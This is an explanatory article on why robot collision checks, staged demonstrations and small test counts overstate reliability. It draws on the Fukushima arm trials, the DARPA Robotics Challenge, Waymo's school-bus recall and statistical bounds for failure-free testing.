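In step 4, many planners check only separate poses along the line between two points. Suppose these poses put the tip of a thin probe 5 cm apart, and a bar 1 cm thick lies across the route. The probe touches the bar for only 1 cm of its travel. If no checked pose falls within that centimetre, the planner returns a path that goes through the bar. If the bar is equally likely to be anywhere along the route, the planner misses it four times out of five. A tool 3 cm wide overlaps the bar for 4 cm of travel, so the planner misses the collision one time in five. With a tool at least 4 cm wide, it always detects the collision.

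Developers often space the checks by joint angle, so the gap between checked positions grows with the arm's reach. When AWE's glovebox arm is at its full reach of 820 mm, turning the shoulder 3.5 degrees moves the tip 5 cm. If the whole 22 m of the Fukushima arm swung from one joint, a turn of 0.13 degrees would move its tip the same distance.

*Experimental Evaluation of Manipulator Teleoperation System Based on Trajectory Planning* (Hashimoto, Tazaki and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner for clearing wreckage at Fukushima. In the team's previous study, the real robot hit its surroundings while following a planned path because the path had too few time steps. The team had needed a margin of about 50 mm around the robot in the model, which closed off narrow gaps. For the new study, they kept a coarse planner that divides the whole movement into 20 to 30 steps, and they added a local planner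 that works out the next small movement every 100 milliseconds. This allowed them to remove the margin. The robot still travels farther between checks at higher speeds, covering 1 cm in 100 milliseconds at 0.1 m/s and 5 cm at 0.5 m/s.

### Ten millimetres of clearance

Even a perfect collision check applies only to the planned path, and a real arm strays from it. For example, a path might clear the mounting frame by 10 mm in the model, but the controller lets the arm drift up to 6 mm from the path, and a calibration error puts the real frame 5 mm from its modeled position. If both errors reduce the clearance, they can total 11 mm, and the arm hits the frame.

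The arm can hit the frame even though the combined error of 7.8 mm seems to leave room. That figure is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, which engineers often use to combine independent errors. It can mislead because a calibration error tends to stay the same from run to run. If that error brings the frame 5 mm closer, the arm has only 5 mm left every time, and it makes contact whenever it drifts further than that towards the frame. Many runs may go well before this happens.

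The errors on a long arm can be far larger. IRID's engineers found that the Fukushima arm, with its original control system, was as much as 98 mm from its position in the virtual model. After they changed the sensors that the controller relied on and applied a correction, the largest difference was 6 mm. The comparison is based on eight runs before the change and apparently only three after it. The improvement was essential because the opening through which the arm enters the reactor leaves a gap of about 10 to 20 mm, according to *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026), a progress report from the plant's owner, TEPCO.

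The model of the surroundings had errors as well. IRID's engineers laser-scanned the mock-up under a water spray like the one in the reactor and built a virtual scene from the scans. As operators drove the arm through the structure below the reactor vessel, the team measured the real gaps and compared them with the gaps on the screen.

| Obstacle | Real gap | Gap in the virtual scene |
|---|---|---|
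| Entrance, passing through | 60 mm | 17 mm |
| Platform opening, passing through | 80 mm | 77 mm |
| Support frame, passing through | 270 mm | 125 mm |
| Entrance, while reaching the bottom | 65 mm | 10 mm |
| Platform opening, while reaching the bottom | 40 mm | 86 mm |
| Control-rod equipment, while reaching the bottom | 50 mm | 118 mm |
| Support frame, while reaching the bottom | 240 mm | 0 mm |

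In most cases the virtual gap was smaller than the real one, which wastes space but is safe. In two cases, it was more than twice the real gap. A planner set to stay at least 60 mm from every obstacle would have accepted both positions, although the real gaps were 40 mm and 50 mm. It would have rejected the last position, where the arm had 240 mm of clearance. The operators succeeded because they had camera views as well as the virtual scene.

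### The rehearsed path and the executed path

A planner that samples at random can return a different path each time it runs. For example, an arm might have to carry a pellet to a can on the other side of its mounting frame. With one random seed, the first branch of the search tree to reach the can might pass in front of the frame with 40 mm of clearance, while with another seed it might pass behind the frame with 8 mm. The task, model and software are the same in both runs, and both paths count as successes.

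If the robot plans again when the real work begins, it may not follow the path that people approved in rehearsal. Repeating the rehearsal helps, but if one seed in twenty leads to the tight route, ten rehearsals with different seeds still have a 60% chance of missing it. Fixing the seed makes the path repeatable only while everything else stays the same. A small change in the start pose or a new scan can change which point in the tree is nearest, and the tree then grows differently from then on. A planner that stops after a set time may also complete fewer rounds on a busy computer.

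A real run can differ from the simulated one even when the planner does not sample at random. The planner that Hashimoto and colleagues used, for example, starts with a whole path and adjusts it to lower a score that includes penalties for collisions. Operators watch the movement on a screen and then order the robot to carry it out. The system stores the coarse path but discards the fine movements they watched and recalculates them during the real run. Any correction the operator makes along the way then changes the result.

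Engineers can remove the problem by saving the checked joint angles and having the robot replay exactly those. The planner then becomes a design tool, and people can inspect its output before anything moves. One of the planners in UKAEA's project offers several valid paths and displays them in a virtual copy of the site, so the operations team can choose one. At Fukushima, TEPCO moves the arm with a program that engineers developed through repeated trials with full-size pipes. The completed trials that TEPCO (2026) lists include passing through the reactor opening and measuring how far the arm bends. Trials like these also check the path against real sagging and tracking errors, at least for the arm's condition that day.

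A frozen path is reliable only in the scene where engineers checked it. It cannot go around a fallen pipe, and the arm must start in the right pose. IRID's operators trained in editing their stored movement files to suit conditions on site. This restores some flexibility, but each edit creates a stretch of path that remains unchecked until someone repeats the trial. These limits may matter little in a glovebox with fixed equipment, but they matter much more in a wrecked reactor.

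### Covering every state of the model

Continuous collision checking covers the movement between checked poses. One form compares the arm's distance from obstacles with how far the arm moves. If the arm is 2 cm from the nearest obstacle at one pose and at the next, and no part of it travels as far as 4 cm between them, no part can have touched anything on the way. In the earlier example the tip travels 5 cm, so this rule cannot rule out a collision. The software then checks a pose halfway along, where the probe is inside the bar, and rejects the path. If the halfway pose had been clear, the software would have applied the same rule to each half, and kept dividing until it had cleared or rejected the whole movement.

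Reachability analysis covers the arm's errors as well as its planned path. Engineers set limits on how wrong the start pose, the calibration and the tracking can be. The software computes a region that contains every position the arm could occupy within those limits, and checks whether the region touches an obstacle. For the path past the mounting frame, the region extends 11 mm to each side, so a clearance of 12 mm passes and one of 10 mm fails, however rarely the two errors coincide.

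The analysis can reject safe paths because the computed region is normally larger than the true one, which is too hard to calculate exactly. Large errors may leave no acceptable path. At Fukushima, no path through the opening was acceptable with an allowance of 98 mm for error, but some could be with 6 mm.

A path that passes gives a much stronger result than a successful run does, because it shows that no combination of the permitted errors leads to a collision within the model. Model checking, which searches every state of a simplified model of the software, gives a similarly strong result. But even if the calculation is flawless, the real arm can still hit something if the model is wrong, for example because a worn gear lets the arm drift 8 mm instead of 6 mm, or because the scan puts an obstacle 118 mm away when it is really 50 mm away.

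### From the simulator to a mock-up

Hashimoto and colleagues tested their planner on hardware partly because it is hard to simulate real camera images and the differences between a model and the actual site. They used a tracked robot with two eight-joint arms and a replica of a damaged part of the Fukushima plant, both at 1/1.8 scale. Four operators each did three tasks. For each task, they spent up to about an hour planning in a simulator in another room, then used the real robot's cameras to guide it as it gripped an obstacle and carried it out.

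In the first task the mock-up matched the simulator, and all four operators finished without a collision, but the real robot had problems that had not appeared in the simulator. Its position shifted slightly relative to the model as its tracks moved, so operators had to realign the two using a range scanner. One operator spent about a third of the working time trying to find a pose from which the scanner could see the object in the robot's grip. Operators could not have prepared for this in the simulator, because the simulated robot had no scanner.

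For the second task, the researchers secretly moved a pipe after the planning stage. Three of the four operators noticed, but the fourth did not, and the robot's hand hit the pipe. The planner had worked correctly, but on a model that still had the pipe in its old position, so it treated the path as clear. One of the other three operators also had a collision, when the hand struck the object it was meant to grip. Collision avoidance was off then, as it has to be when a robot grips something.

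The team's log of the first task shows the robot staying at least 40 mm from its surroundings except while gripping and cutting. The team reports a similar pattern for every operator in all three tasks, and takes it as confirmation that collision avoidance worked as expected. But the log records distances between models of the robot and its environment, so it could show a safe distance even as the real hand approached the real pipe. Such a log is an unreliable way to detect collisions, and the team learned of the contact because people were watching the robot.

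In the third task, a structure fell forward while the robot was gripping a pipe, and all four operators still succeeded. Two of them did not update the model afterwards, which saved time but, in the researchers' view, raised the risk of a collision on the way out. The trial cannot show how often such collisions would happen in real work, because it had only four operators and the surprises were staged. It also did not reproduce the forces of cutting. Magnets held the parts together, and a cut counted as done when the blade touched the right place. To deal with the moved pipe, the researchers mainly propose that the system scan continuously and warn the operator when the scene no longer matches the model.

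Peterson's *Industrial automation and control in hazardous nuclear environments* describes a glovebox project in which a seven-joint arm used a small punch to break up stand-ins for the hollow plutonium hemispheres found in nuclear weapons. The planning method worked on a laboratory test bed. The natural give in the hardware was enough to complete the task, but Peterson concluded that force-control software would make the work safer and more efficient. A check for collision-free paths could not have shown whether force control would help, because the punch has to touch the hemisphere.

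Some faults are unrelated to the path. Trials of the Fukushima arm on its mock-up exposed parts that had deteriorated with age, according to TEPCO's February 2026 progress report. Engineers replaced them, fitted new drives to the joints and confirmed that the reassembled arm worked. In July 2026, with the arm installed beside the reactor, the brake on one joint failed to release. The engineers found no electrical fault and decided that the motor needed replacing. The arm began to enter the reactor on 2 October, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026).

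## Why do robots that succeeded in demonstrations fail in use?

A robot that succeeds in a demonstration can fail later because a part is worn or broken, like the Fukushima arm's brake. Other reasons include how people chose or staged the run, and later changes to the software or surroundings.

### Choosing the run

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a car driving itself to the company's offices. A caption stated that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. According to later testimony by Ashok Elluswamy, a Tesla engineer, which Reuters reported in January 2023, the car followed a route that the team had already mapped in 3D. Drivers took over during test runs, and one car hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park itself. Elluswamy said the aim was to portray what was possible to build, not what customers could buy at the time.

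The video supports that modest claim. But viewers could not tell how many takes Tesla had filmed, and the takes it left out were the best available evidence of how the car would behave in ordinary driving.

Demonstrations can mislead people even when nobody intends it, because laboratories tend to publish the runs that worked. A person who follows robotics through videos therefore sees mostly successes.

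### A course that somebody else built

In 2015 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held the finals of its Robotics Challenge, a contest for robots that might work in a disaster like the one at Fukushima. The tasks included driving a car and getting out of it, opening a door, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall, crossing rubble and climbing stairs. DARPA deliberately gave the operators a slow and unreliable connection to their robots. Only three of the 23 teams completed all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report.

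In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, who had competed as the joint team WPI-CMU, compared voluntary reports from the teams with videos of the event. Several teams had practised on replicas of the course, but the authors found that small differences from the practice conditions caused trouble. The winning team, KAIST, had problems because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm and fell. WPI-CMU had to adjust settings that had been stable on its replica, perhaps because its robot was running on a battery for the first time.

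Most of the humanoids fell, and no two-legged robot that fell got up again. Some wheeled and tracked robots also fell, including CHIMP, which was designed so that falling would not be a concern. CHIMP performed very differently on the two days.

Human operators caused many of the failures. Each of the top six teams made at least one major operator error that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Three teams also had software bugs that caused falls or poor performance, despite extensive testing in simulation and on replica courses. One of them, IHMC, had worked hard to follow good software practice and still had a bug that helped cause a fall on the stairs.

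Atkeson and colleagues do not break the errors down by percentage, and a team that volunteers its own report may leave things out. Their conclusion is still striking because they entered the contest believing that the robots were the problem. They came to believe that the problem was the operators, who were also responsible for much of the robots' good performance.

These machines are more than ten years old, so we can infer little about current robots from their failure rates. The contest is still useful because many teams attempted the same course under conditions they did not control. The researchers wrote that their field had produced many videos of robots performing convincingly, yet most robots did poorly when somebody else ran the test.

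### Help from people

Every robot in the finals was partly autonomous and partly controlled remotely. Operators, who had practised for months, usually pointed out objects in the camera images, while software handled balance and planned the footsteps. Robohub pointed out that viewers of the popular videos of robots falling over may not have known that people were helping.

People also help by rescuing the robot. Robohub reports that teams did almost all their testing with a crane, hoist or tether to catch a falling machine. DARPA did not allow safety lines at the rehearsal for the finals, and both IHMC and WPI-CMU skipped most of the tasks there. The WPI-CMU researchers feared that a fall would wreck their robot. *NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes how their controller checked for signs of an approaching failure and stopped the robot so that a remote operator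 had time to step in. They judged that, of the teams that attempted every task, only theirs and CHIMP's would have been useful in a real disaster, where nobody could walk in and pick the robot up.

Undisclosed human control makes evidence about a robot's hardware look like evidence about its software. In January 2024 Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus, folding a shirt. He then added that Optimus could not yet do this autonomously, and that it would one day manage without a fixed table and a box holding a single shirt. The video shows that the robot's hands can fold a shirt when a person guides them, but without Musk's note many viewers would have concluded that the robot could fold one on its own.

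The company 1X was more open about its home robot, NEO, in October 2025. Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw the robot do. The robot took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. Because Stern knew about the operator, she could tell that the robot was far slower than a person even with human judgement behind it.

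*Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learning robots, defines autonomy by how much a robot depends on people to do the task, recover from errors and keep operating. By this definition, a robot that folds shirts unaided is only partly autonomous if someone has to untangle it after every tenth shirt.

### Minutes and months

A demonstration often lasts a few minutes, which is too short for many hardware failures to appear. WPI-CMU's robot, an Atlas humanoid from Boston Dynamics, ran for hours or at most days between failures. Its forearm motors overheated and shut down. Atkeson and colleagues called the team's plan to use both hands for the drilling task a big mistake. Using two hands was more robust when both arms worked, but both electric forearms rarely worked at the same time.

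Suppose a robot fails once every ten hours on average, and is equally likely to fail at any moment. It has a 99% chance of getting through a five-minute demonstration without failing, but only a 37% chance of getting through a ten-hour shift. Real robots can fail more often late in a shift because heat and wear build up.

Some companies have begun to publish data from longer use. In February 2025 the American company Figure released a video of two humanoids putting away groceries together. In November 2025 it reported on robots it had deployed at a BMW factory in South Carolina to load sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture. Over about eleven months, they ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, or roughly one every 50 seconds of running time. Figure said the forearm was the most common point of hardware failure.

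The factory figures are much stronger evidence than the grocery video, but they come from a different job. The factory fixture stays in one place and the parts are always the same, while groceries vary in shape and weight, and people leave them anywhere. The totals of hours and parts also do not show how often a worker had to step in.

### From one skill to general ability

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in a 2017 essay that people confuse performance with competence. Performance is how well a machine does one task, and competence is the wider ability that we would expect of a person who did it equally well. In one of his examples, a person who can caption a photograph of people playing frisbee also knows roughly what shape a frisbee is and how far somebody can throw one, but a program that writes the same caption may know neither.

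A person who demonstrates one skill usually has related ones. Anyone who can fold a shirt can almost certainly fold a towel, and will stop if the shirt turns out to be wet. When viewers watch a robot fold a shirt, they assume from their experience of people that it has these other abilities too.

Most teams in the DARPA Robotics Challenge finals did not program their robots to cope with wide variation, because they knew in advance what kinds of door handle and valve to expect. The software typically had a single plan for each task. A robot's success in opening the valve on the course was therefore almost no evidence that it could open valves in general.

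Brooks's warning probably applies less strongly to newer robots that use large models trained on text, images and the movements of many other robots. Such a model may recognise a cup it has never seen. But Gao and colleagues note that recognising a cup does not establish how to grip it, and that a robot can make the movements of washing a cup without cleaning it. Developers still have to measure each ability.

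### An arm in a radiation cell

Even a fair demonstration tests the robot only in its condition that day. At the DARPA finals, IHMC's robot fell on the first day and damaged its hip. After its second run, the team sent it on a victory walk, and it lurched to one side and then shut down without warning, according to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*.

Radiation can damage a robot even if it never falls or hits anything. Zhang, Hutson and colleagues (2020), in *Irradiation Assessment of a Lightweight Industrial Robot*, exposed a seven-jointed KUKA arm, of a type suited to gloveboxes, to gamma rays from cobalt-60. They made the arm sweep through the same arc once a minute and kept its end about 1 m from the source, where it received nearly 10 grays (Gy, a unit of absorbed radiation dose) an hour.

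After about 9.3 hours, the second joint began to follow its commands less accurately. The team then held the arm still with its motors powered. About seven hours later, the last joint's angle sensor failed, and the arm's safety system locked every joint. By then the last joint had received 164 Gy of radiation.

Three cameras filmed the arm, and the researchers noticed no obvious difference between its movements on video and the positions its sensors measured. A visitor would probably have thought the robot was healthy even after its second joint had begun to degrade.

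The 164 Gy figure comes from a single arm, and Zhang and colleagues warn that another might fail at a higher or lower dose. It also applies only to the joint closest to the source. The joint at the base received about 7 Gy in total, so its tolerance beyond that is unknown. The second joint had received only about 4 Gy when its accuracy fell. The researchers had no access to the motor currents, which made it hard to identify the cause.

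They estimate that dose rates in stores for intermediate-level nuclear waste are typically below 1 Gy an hour. At 1 Gy an hour, the last joint would reach 164 Gy after about a week of continuous exposure. Even if the arm worked well on its first day, the operator would need to know when to take it out, because an arm that locks in a radioactive cell is difficult to retrieve.

### School buses and a software fix

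New software can change a robot's behaviour much faster than wear can. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, installs new software across its whole fleet. In September 2025, some of its cars began driving past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Texas law requires drivers to stop for these buses and wait while their signals are on.

Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator. Its cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. The behaviour had not appeared before the release, so a successful demonstration with the older software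 would not have revealed it. Waymo found the first known case through on-road monitoring.

Waymo's engineers wrote a fix, which the company installed in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, after a "successful validation" that the filing mentions but does not describe. In December Waymo announced a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which already had the fix. The company said it believed the recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service near schools, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported.

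School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more violations after Waymo told it on 5 November that the updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because some of the cars may not have received it yet. Later violations are harder to explain that way. In early December the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses, and the company tested two cars there for four hours. Two or three more violations followed, and by mid-January the district's total was 24. An official named Pickford told the Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning."

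One of the later cases had a different cause from the one in the recall filing. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The fix may have worked as its engineers intended, but the assistant's wrong answer led to the same failure. Trials in a car park would reveal this problem only if they included remote assistants working as they do on a normal day.

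Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, so Waymo's share is small. Without knowing how often Waymo's cars meet a stopped bus, nobody can tell from these totals whether they do better or worse than human drivers.

The investigators added another incident, from 25 March, to their inquiry, according to Talk 1370. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the regulator began to examine whether the fix was adequate in 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was fully in place. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, but Bot Mutiny could not check this (*NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*,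 2026). The regulator has not found that the fix itself was defective, but the failure continued after Waymo had tested the fix and considered it sufficient.

### In defence of demonstrations

A funder deciding whether to pay for the next stage of a project often needs to know only that the idea is possible, and one genuine success can show that. Demonstrations also force teams to run all the parts together. The DARPA finals exposed problems with batteries, heat and lost connections that teams could easily have missed while working on a single component. WPI-CMU lost contact with its robot for at least six minutes in an area where it expected full communications, and realised afterwards that it could easily have programmed the robot to carry on alone.

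Public failures can also help decide where research money goes. Atkeson and colleagues concluded that the most cost-effective improvement would be better ways for people to control robots. Zhang and colleagues' test likewise showed that a sensor might need protection from radiation.

An audience can also come away too pessimistic. A compilation of falls from the DARPA finals drew 1.4 million views in its first month, and Atkeson and colleagues complained that people took a superficial message from it. The compilation was as selective as a video showing only successes would be. Robohub pointed out that it left out how much the robots had improved since the 2013 trials, when they had relied on tethers and much more remote control.

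### What a demonstration should disclose

Most of the problems with staging would matter much less if developers published a few facts with each demonstration:

- Number of attempts: how many runs the team made, including abandoned ones, and how it chose the run it showed. One success in one attempt and one success in thirty look the same on film.
- Autonomy: which decisions people made, whether they were in the room or elsewhere, and whether they could take over. If remote staff will help the robot in use, their errors belong in the results.
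- Speed of playback: how much faster the film runs than the robot did, and where the editor cut it. An arm filmed at a quarter of the speed shown would hit a glovebox window with sixteen times as much energy if it really moved that fast.
- Resets: how often somebody restarted the software, put an object back or caught the robot, and how long the robot ran between these interventions.
- Preparation: what the team mapped, tuned, fixed in place or removed beforehand, and which objects the robot had practised with. The team should also record the software version and the condition of the hardware, so that a later user can tell whether the robot has changed since the demonstration.

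## How many successful runs support a claim of reliability?

Suppose the glovebox team reports every run its arm has made, and the arm put the pellet in the can ten times out of ten. Because the team left no runs out, the results are fair evidence of how often the arm succeeds, but they are weaker evidence than most people would guess.

### Ten out of ten

If the arm's true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is *pⁿ*. An arm that succeeds 74% of the time has a 5% chance of ten successes in a row, and a worse arm has a smaller chance. So either the arm's success rate is at least 74%, or the team has seen a result that had at most a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call this 95% confidence in a success rate of at least 74%.

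Solving *pⁿ* = 0.05 gives the general bound, *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*). For a single successful run, the bound is 5%.

| Success rate claimed | Runs needed with no failure | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

"95% confidence" means that an engineer who used this method on many robots would set the bound too high for at most about one in twenty of them. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular arm's success rate is above 74%. That chance would depend on what the engineer knew about the arm beforehand.

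A shortcut called the rule of three gives nearly the same answers. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so after *n* clean runs the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Three hundred clean runs support a failure rate below 1%, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%. The rule overestimates the upper limit, giving 30% for ten runs when the exact figure is 26%.

When some runs fail, engineers can use the Clopper-Pearson interval. Its lower end is the success rate *p* at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have only a small chance of happening. For one failure in *n* runs and a 5% chance, *p* is the solution to *pⁿ* + *npⁿ*⁻¹(1 − *p*) = 0.05, where the terms on the left are the chances of no failures and of exactly one. Nine successes in ten runs support a success rate of at least 61%, compared with 74% for ten in ten. Fifty-eight successes in 59 runs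 support at least 92%.

Many researchers use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, but Gao and colleagues warn that it is unreliable when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If an arm succeeds in all ten trials, the formula gives a confidence interval of zero width, as if the team had proved that the arm never fails.

The team also has to fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose it plans 59 runs, has one failure, and then continues to 93 because the table allows one failure in 93. This gives it two chances to pass, so an arm with a success rate of exactly 95% would pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

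### Breaking the assumptions

The runs have to be independent. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, the robot does one job after another without a reset, so each job depends on the state that earlier jobs left behind. Counting the jobs as separate observations would make the results look more certain than they are, so the paper recommends normally treating the whole run as one observation. Suppose an arm completes ten shifts of 30 jobs without a failure. If the 300 jobs were independent, this would support a success rate of at least 99% per job. But if one bad camera calibration can spoil a whole shift, there are only ten independent observations, which support a success rate of at least 74% per shift. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for dependence between runs with a model in which the chance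 of a failure depends on whether the previous run failed.

The runs also have to come from real operating conditions, in the proportions in which they occur, which engineers call the operational profile. If one real job in ten involves a scratched window, and the arm always fails behind scratched glass, its true success rate is at most 90%. A team that tests only behind clear glass could record 299 clean runs and claim a 99% success rate. Adding a few runs with scratched windows would reveal the problem, but they would need to make up about one run in ten for the team to estimate the success rate directly.

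The system must stay the same across all the runs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires any reliability claim from testing to rest on runs of the same version of the software. Even a repair starts a new series. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, and that the only apparent way to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time without seeing the fix cause a failure.

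Finally, the oracle has to classify runs correctly. If it misses half of all failures at random, 59 clean runs support a success rate of only about 90%. Sometimes the robot itself judges whether it has succeeded. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) describes a robot-hand experiment in which the researchers measured the error when the controller predicted that it had reached the goal and stopped. For *RoboPSer* (2026), a project on pen-spinning robots, an independent rater rescored 250 of the filmed trials and agreed with every original score. This agreement shows that the researchers applied their criterion consistently, but not that the criterion was right.

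A safety monitor that stops the arm is harder to score. If it halts the arm near a window and nothing breaks, the run doesn't show what would have happened without the halt. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that engineers then have to reconstruct that outcome from the logs, and that the answer depends on the model they use.

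### Claims that testing cannot reach

An arm that moves 20 pellets a day, 250 days a year, makes 5,000 transfers a year. With a 99.9% success rate, it would fail about five times a year, and the 3,000 clean runs needed to support that rate would take about seven months. If the owner wants no more than one failure in 20 years, the arm can fail at most once in 100,000 transfers, and the test to support that rate would take 60 years.

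Aircraft makers face an extreme version of this problem. A common requirement for passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that this requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test for a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. A system that reliable runs for an average of ten billion hours before it fails. On average, testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would take 114 years.

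Repairing the software as faults appear does not shorten the test enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from an experimental program that became more reliable as programmers removed its bugs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and waiting for the last of those to cause a failure would take about 340,000 years. The faults that remain late in testing rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

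Faster testing helps when a system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing if engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. A system that handles ten inputs a second, as flight controls do, would still need more than a million years. A robot arm's controller handles inputs at a rate much closer to that of flight controls.

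Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using a different argument. They found that if an observer with no prior knowledge watches a program run for *t* hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another *t* hours without failing is one half. This observer would need to watch a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more.

The best-known calculation for robots is for driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the zero-failure bound to show that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to support a rate no higher than this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. To measure the death rate to within 20%, instead of only bounding it, testers would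 need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to support the same claim about their rates.

Fleets have grown since 2016. Waymo's school-bus recall covered 3,067 cars, which at the same pace would drive 275 million miles in about five months. Distance is no longer the main obstacle for the largest fleets, but they would have to drive those miles without a single death, and the company would have to keep the same software throughout.

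### Starting with some confidence

The calculations so far leave out what engineers know about a system before they test it. In Bayesian inference, an assessor uses this knowledge to state how likely each possible failure rate is, which is called the prior, and then updates the prior with the test results. But few assessors can honestly state a complete prior, and when failures are rare, the answer depends heavily on the details of the prior.

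*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*. Of all the priors that fit this belief, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. Suppose the assessor wants to make the weaker claim that the failure rate is no higher than *b*, where *b* is greater than *ε*. If the test has no failures, the least favourable prior places 90% of the probability at *ε* and the other 10% just above *b*. Each run without a failure then multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by (1 − *ε*)/(1 − *b*).

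Suppose the goal for the glovebox arm is one failure in 10,000 runs and the claim is one in 100. An assessor who starts with 90% confidence that the arm meets the goal has odds of 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% in the claim requires odds of 19 to 1, so the runs only have to multiply the starting odds by 2.1, which takes 76 clean runs instead of 299. The table also gives the number of miles driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are as safe as human drivers, if the goal is a death rate a hundred times lower. Zhao and colleagues calculated the car figures for starting confidence of 10% and 90%, and the other Bayesian figures follow from the same formula.

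| Prior confidence in the goal | Clean runs for a 99% success rate | Miles without a death |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76 | 69 million |
| 50% | 296 | 273 million |
| 10% | 517 | 476 million |
| Bound without a prior | 299 | 275 million |

An assessor who started with 95% confidence that the robot met the goal would not need any runs. The method therefore relies on prior confidence for much of what testing would otherwise have to show, and the claim is only as good as the reasons for the initial 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. They also suggest looking at how many similar systems turned out to be free of safety faults after passing similar checks.

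Such a track record is hard to build. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a development method has succeeded all *n* times it was used, an observer who knows nothing else should expect it to succeed next time with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier systems that all met the goal. If the goal is at most one failure in 10,000 runs, showing that each system met it would take about 30,000 runs without a failure. A strong prior for a robot therefore has to rest mostly on something engineers can analyse, such as a mechanical stop or a simple cut-off circuit.

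The method also assumes that runs are independent and have a constant chance of failure, and it can never support a claim stronger than the goal. A single failure greatly increases the testing required. To claim a death rate of about 0.4 per 100 million miles, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would need roughly 190 million miles without a death, but 3.88 billion miles if there were one death. The requirement rises because the least favourable prior then allows for the possibility that a car meeting the goal is almost perfect, which would make a death strong evidence that this car does not meet it.

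An assessor can be conservative in one part of the calculation and still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Salako and Muhammad found that this can happen when records count failures without giving their type. For example, a log might not distinguish a monitor's unnecessary stops from the dangers it missed.

### Carrying evidence over an update

The strict approach is to restart the count of successful runs after every software update. This wastes evidence if the update only changed the colour of a warning on the operator's screen. But keeping the whole count would have been a mistake after the Waymo release that led to the school-bus violations.

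An argument that the new version is no worse than the old one could justify keeping some of the old evidence. Zhao and colleagues assign a probability to this argument being correct. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim in the table. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million.

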